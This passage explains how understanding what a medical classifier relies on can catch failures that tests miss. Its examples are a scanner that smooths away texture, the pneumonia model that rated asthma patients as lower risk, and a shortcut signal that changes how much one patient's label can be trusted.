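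Explanations can also help with conditions that cannot be tested yet. A hospital deciding whether to buy a new scanner has no images from it to test. If an investigator knows that the classifier relies on fine texture, and that the new scanner smooths this texture away, she can warn the hospital before any patients are scanned. The hospital should still check her prediction with images from the new scanner, but a test record from the old scanner could not have provided the warning.

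Sometimes a test measures the wrong outcome. A neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than competing models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. The network's predictions were right for patients who received this care, so a test against past outcomes would have confirmed them. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have taken away the treatment that lowered the risk. The network used patient records, but the same thing could happen with an image classifier.

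The researchers preferred a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. Someone who had thought carefully about what the data measured might have found the problem without a readable model. A trial in which the network decided who received intensive care could also have revealed it, but it would have risked patients' lives.

Finally, an explanation can show which part of a test record applies to a particular patient. In the shortcut example, a doctor at the first hospital who knows only the overall accuracy would expect a label to be wrong about 2% of the time. If she knows that the classifier relies on the signal and sees that the signal is missing from her patient's X-ray, she should expect the label to be wrong 45% of the time. Both figures come from the same 3,000 test images, but she can use the second only if she knows what the classifier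 responds to.
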